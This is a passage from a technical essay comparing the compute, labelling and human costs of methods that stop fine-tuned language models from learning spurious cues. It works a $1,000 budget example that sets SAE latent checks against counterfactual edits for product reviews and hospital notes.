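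Labelling a dictionary of 8,192 latents three times each takes up to 24,576 calls to a language model. Trying different settings multiplies both the training and the labelling. Mu and Chen's main experiments and appendix cover 12 SAEs (three types at two layers of two models), which required 4.9 billion training tokens and up to 326,000 labelling calls. Group labels from a simple rule, such as whether a review contains "parcel", require no language model calls.

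Human time is harder to measure. Casademunt and colleagues describe the manual work in CAFT as significant. Ranking the latents by attribution reduces this work and takes little compute. Mu and Chen scored every latent on their full test set in about six minutes on one GPU.

The extra computation during fine-tuning is usually small. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to process one token. Projecting one direction out of an activation with 4,096 entries takes about 16,000. Running an SAE encoder with 65,536 latents takes about 540 million, or 4% of the forward pass. Penalties on input gradients take much more computation because they need second derivatives. JTT and GRASP need a complete extra fine-tuning run to find out what the model learns naively. CAFT also needs one when it takes its directions from differences between the original and fine-tuned models.

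Access to the model's internals may matter more than computation. Projecting, steering and penalising all require code that can use those internals during training. If a firm fine-tunes through a service that accepts only a file of examples, it can't use these methods, but it can still edit, filter or duplicate examples and add inoculation prompts.

The methods also lose accuracy on familiar data, and part of this loss is unavoidable. The review model loses 5 points on data like its training data when it gives up the cue. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0% in Ravuru and Srivastava's runs. Group DRO and SCER each lost nearly 4 points on CivilComments in Park and colleagues' runs, but neither lost more than half a point on MultiNLI. A loss as large as LEACE's 15 points means the method has removed useful information along with the cue.

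Developers should also consider not fine-tuning. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached an F1 of 0.324 on the hospital notes without training on the task. Mu and Chen's best CAST model reached 0.323 at the standard threshold and 0.341 with a tuned threshold. A hospital may still have good reasons to prefer a small model it can run and inspect itself.

### One budget spent two ways

Suppose the review firm has $1,000 to spend on either labelled latents or counterfactual examples. The prices here are my assumptions, meant only to show what the answer depends on:

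- A reviewer costs $30 an hour, a call to a language model costs a tenth of a cent, and a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second costs $3 an hour.
- A person needs 3 minutes to check a latent's label, 5 minutes to edit a review by hand, or 1 minute to check an edit that a language model has written.
- The firm uses a 7-billion-parameter model and has to train its own SAE with 8,192 latents on 410 million tokens.

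Running the model on those tokens takes about 16 hours and costs $48, even if every token passes through all the layers. An SAE of this size adds little to that. Labelling the latents three times costs $25. The remaining $927 pays for 31 hours of a reviewer's time, enough to check 618 latents.

For $1,000, a team can get 400 edits written by hand, or almost 2,000 written by a language model and checked by a person. Each machine-written edit costs about 50 cents. Nearly all of that is for the person, and the rest covers one model call to write the edit and another to screen it. The human check is worth paying for, because when Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that had passed automatic screening, they found that 6 had changed the correct label.

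| Purchase for $1,000 | Quantity | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Latents checked by a person | 618 of 8,192 | Candidates to suppress, if the cue is among them |
| Edits written by hand | 400 | Cue right in 69% of the reviews instead of 95% |
| Machine-written edits, checked | 1,990 | Twice as many as it takes to balance the groups |

The second row assumes that annotators who don't know the cue reverse the opinion in 400 randomly chosen reviews. The cue matches the label in only 20 of the edited reviews, so it matches in 970 of all 1,400, or about 69%. The content matches the label in at least 90%, so the content becomes the better predictor.

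Counterfactual edits are clearly the better choice for the reviews. Ranking latents by attribution would probably put the cue's latent near the top, because the model relies on the cue, but the firm would still have to suppress that latent with a method such as CAFT, which doesn't always work. If the firm already knows that "parcel" is the cue, a script can insert and delete the word for free.

The answer changes for hospital notes. Mu and Chen's notes run to about 5,000 tokens, so even a quick edit might take a clinician 20 minutes. At $120 an hour, $1,000 buys 25 edited notes. Editing a note also can't reverse its label, because the label records whether the patient died within 30 days. The same $1,000 would cover the SAE, the automatic labels and a clinician's check of about 150 latents. The hospital should first try a script if one can find the artefacts. Otherwise, it would do better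 to spend the money on checking latents than on editing notes.

Interpretability signals are also the better choice when a pattern can't be described by a simple rule about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava's search can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, because each pattern has to be a rule that a line of code can check. A latent that fires on a boastful tone could detect such a shortcut. Researchers could even group examples by whether the latent fires, then use those groups for Group DRO or last-layer retraining. The interpretability signal would then be used to find the problem without being part of the loss.

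A firm that doesn't know which cue its model relies on could split the money in a similar way. After spending $73 on the SAE and its automatic labels, it could pay a person $150 to check the 100 latents with the largest attributions. The remaining $777 would buy about 1,500 checked edits aimed at whatever cues the person found. I would choose this over spending the whole budget on either the SAE work or the edits, mainly because the edits still help if the person misreads a latent.
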